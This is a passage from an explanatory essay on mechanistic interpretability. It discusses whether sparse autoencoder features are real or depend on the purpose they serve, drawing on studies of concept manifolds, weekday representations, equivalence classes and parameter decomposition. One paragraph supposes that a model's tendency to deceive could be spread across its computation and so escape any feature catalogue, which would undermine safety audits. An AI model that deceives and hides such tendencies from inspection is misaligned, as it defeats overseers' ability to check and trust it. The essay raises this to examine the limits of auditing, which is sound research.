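In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extend the explanation to curved shapes called manifolds. They found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures and colours along such shapes. An SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that together span the space around it, or with many latents that each cover a small region, such as a narrow range of temperatures. Different training runs can divide the same manifold into different regions.

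In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, with many redundant latents active for each point. In their synthetic data, dilution worsened as more latents were allowed to be active at once. This may be why dictionaries with many active latents are so hard to reproduce. They conclude that the shapes should be the basic units of interpretability, and that researchers should look for groups of latents that together describe one shape.

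The days of the week may be a poor example of this. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days are seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. When they moved an activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Ordinary text produced activations clustered at the seven days, with almost none between them.

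Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle of weekdays, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift for clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours.

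If the activations occupy only seven positions, the choice of axes is no longer arbitrary. As with the pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the sparsest accurate dictionary has one latent along each occupied direction, and training should favour it whatever the random seed. The list would then contain seven features, one for each day. But the model seems to do calendar sums using the angle, which belongs to the circle as a whole, so a description of that computation would have one variable with seven values. Even if every seed produced the same latents, that would not show which description is right.

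### The case for letting the purpose decide

Supporters of the purpose-relative view accept both descriptions. They place features on a spectrum from memorised cases, through groups of similar cases, to the basic variables of a computation.

Suppose a network has to name the object in a picture, which is a red cube, a blue cube, a red egg or a blue egg, and researchers have twenty pictures. They could describe the network with two variables, colour and shape. They could also use four features, one for each kind of object, or twenty, one for each picture. All three descriptions can predict what the network does on the twenty pictures. An SAE might move from the first description to the last as its dictionary grows.

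Each description has its uses. Software testers often divide possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then test a few from each group. Similarly, if a network treats all blue eggs alike, a description with four features leaves only four cases to check, even if the network computes colour and shape separately. A separate feature for each case is also sometimes right. No rule connects celebrities to their birthdays, so a network that knows the birthdays has probably memorised them one by one.

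However, the descriptions aren't equally good for every purpose. If the network computes colour and shape separately, researchers can use the two-variable description to predict what will happen when they change only the colour or when a new combination appears, but they can't predict either from a list of twenty pictures. This gives someone who wants to know how the network will behave in new situations a reason to prefer the variables it computes with, and both sides agree on this.

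Problems with the strong feature hypothesis also support the purpose-relative view. According to this hypothesis, a network's computation consists entirely of directions, each representing one simple, understandable thing, so a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. This is a much stronger claim than the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis.

One difficulty is that nobody has said what makes a concept simple. For example, it isn't obvious whether a complete list of features should include "dog", breeds such as "greyhound" and "poodle", or both. Some variables may also make sense only within a computation, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times.

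A more serious difficulty is that a system can act as if it knew something without having any state that represents it. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched many moves ahead and compared the resulting positions. The choice comes from the whole search, and no part of the program has to contain the reason for it. Similarly, a network could follow the rule for how knights move through many small computations, none of which represents the rule. If a tendency to deceive worked like this, a complete catalogue of directions wouldn't include it.

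This argument shows only what is possible. Nobody has shown that a language model performs a long search while computing a single token, and many properties, such as subject number, have directions of their own. But the possibility undermines the plan of proving a model safe by checking every item in a catalogue of features, because that plan fails if even one dangerous tendency has no corresponding item.

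Joshi and colleagues offer a more general argument. Evidence about a network, they say, identifies an equivalence class, which is a set of explanations that the available observations and experiments can't tell apart. Reconstruction is a simple case. Suppose an encoder *r* and a decoder *q* rebuild an activation *x* with the error

‖*x* − *q*(*r*(*x*))‖²

For any invertible function *a*, the encoder *a*⁻¹∘*r* and the decoder *q*∘*a* have exactly the same error as *r* and *q*, because *a* undoes *a*⁻¹. If one solution has a latent for speech and another for music, a different solution with the same error can have two latents that each mix speech and music. A sparsity penalty excludes many of these alternatives but not all, as the rotated axes show.

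How much of this ambiguity matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that mixing the latents linearly doesn't harm classification, because a linear classifier can compensate for it. Steering may need only the right group of latents, even if the group is divided incorrectly, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual latent.

Joshi and colleagues do not conclude that any description that works is acceptable, because a method may succeed in tests for reasons that hold only there. Researchers can expect it to succeed elsewhere only if they have ruled out the explanations of its success under which it would fail there. Joshi and colleagues also stress that new experiments can shrink the class. For example, two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. On this account, a description has to be as precise as its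 purpose requires, though the evidence limits how precise it can be.

### The realist's reply

A realist about features thinks that some descriptions match divisions in the network itself. Sharkey and colleagues describe this hope as "carving neural networks at their joints". Realists can accept equivalence classes and point out that what all members of a class share doesn't depend on anyone's choice. Similarly, the distance from Paris to Rome is the same wherever mapmakers put zero longitude. If different dictionaries give different axes for the same plane, the plane is a good candidate for something real.

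The study of 96 SAEs gives this reply its best support. About half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and these carried most of the information relevant to predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. The two networks had the same architecture and the SAEs were trained the same way, so the stability must depend at least partly on what GPT-2 had learned. Latents from the random network could still receive high scores for their labels, so the usual label scores, unlike stability, don't reliably distinguish a trained network from a random one.

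The unstable latents support the realist less clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace containing one run's unstable latents fits another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own subspace does. Barez and colleagues suggest that broad clusters of latents with related meanings may be more consistent than individual latents. But the shared subspace is large, with about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure. We learn little about what a feature is from knowing that it lies somewhere in more than half of the activation space. The subspace might also be shared only because the activations vary most there. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism of instability but don't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

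The realist also has to explain why the list changes with the size of the dictionary. All 96 SAEs had 16,384 latents. Stitching suggests that dictionaries of another size would contain new latents and different combinations, which might be just as stable from seed to seed. A realist could plausibly say that the network has features at several levels, so that "scientist" and "Einstein" are both real, but would then have to drop the requirement that features be atomic. This position is also close to that of Williams and colleagues, who agree that mechanisms are real and deny only that any single level is the correct one.

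Researchers still disagree about whether each level has one correct list of features. More SAE runs can't settle this, because every SAE works only with activations. Shi and colleagues note that it is sometimes possible to recover the values of features without determining their directions, and that even identifying a direction doesn't establish how the network uses it. A realist therefore needs evidence from the rest of the network, which could distinguish between dictionaries that fit the activations equally well.

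Parameter decomposition is one attempt to get such evidence, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a version of it to a language model. Splitting up the weights constrains the answer more than reconstructing activations does, since the parts have to add up to the weights and account for what the network computes. But the weights form a single vector with no obvious division into parts, so the method still has to assume that the right decomposition is the one that needs the fewest active parts. The realist's position would be much stronger if runs with different seeds and different numbers of parts produced the same mechanisms.
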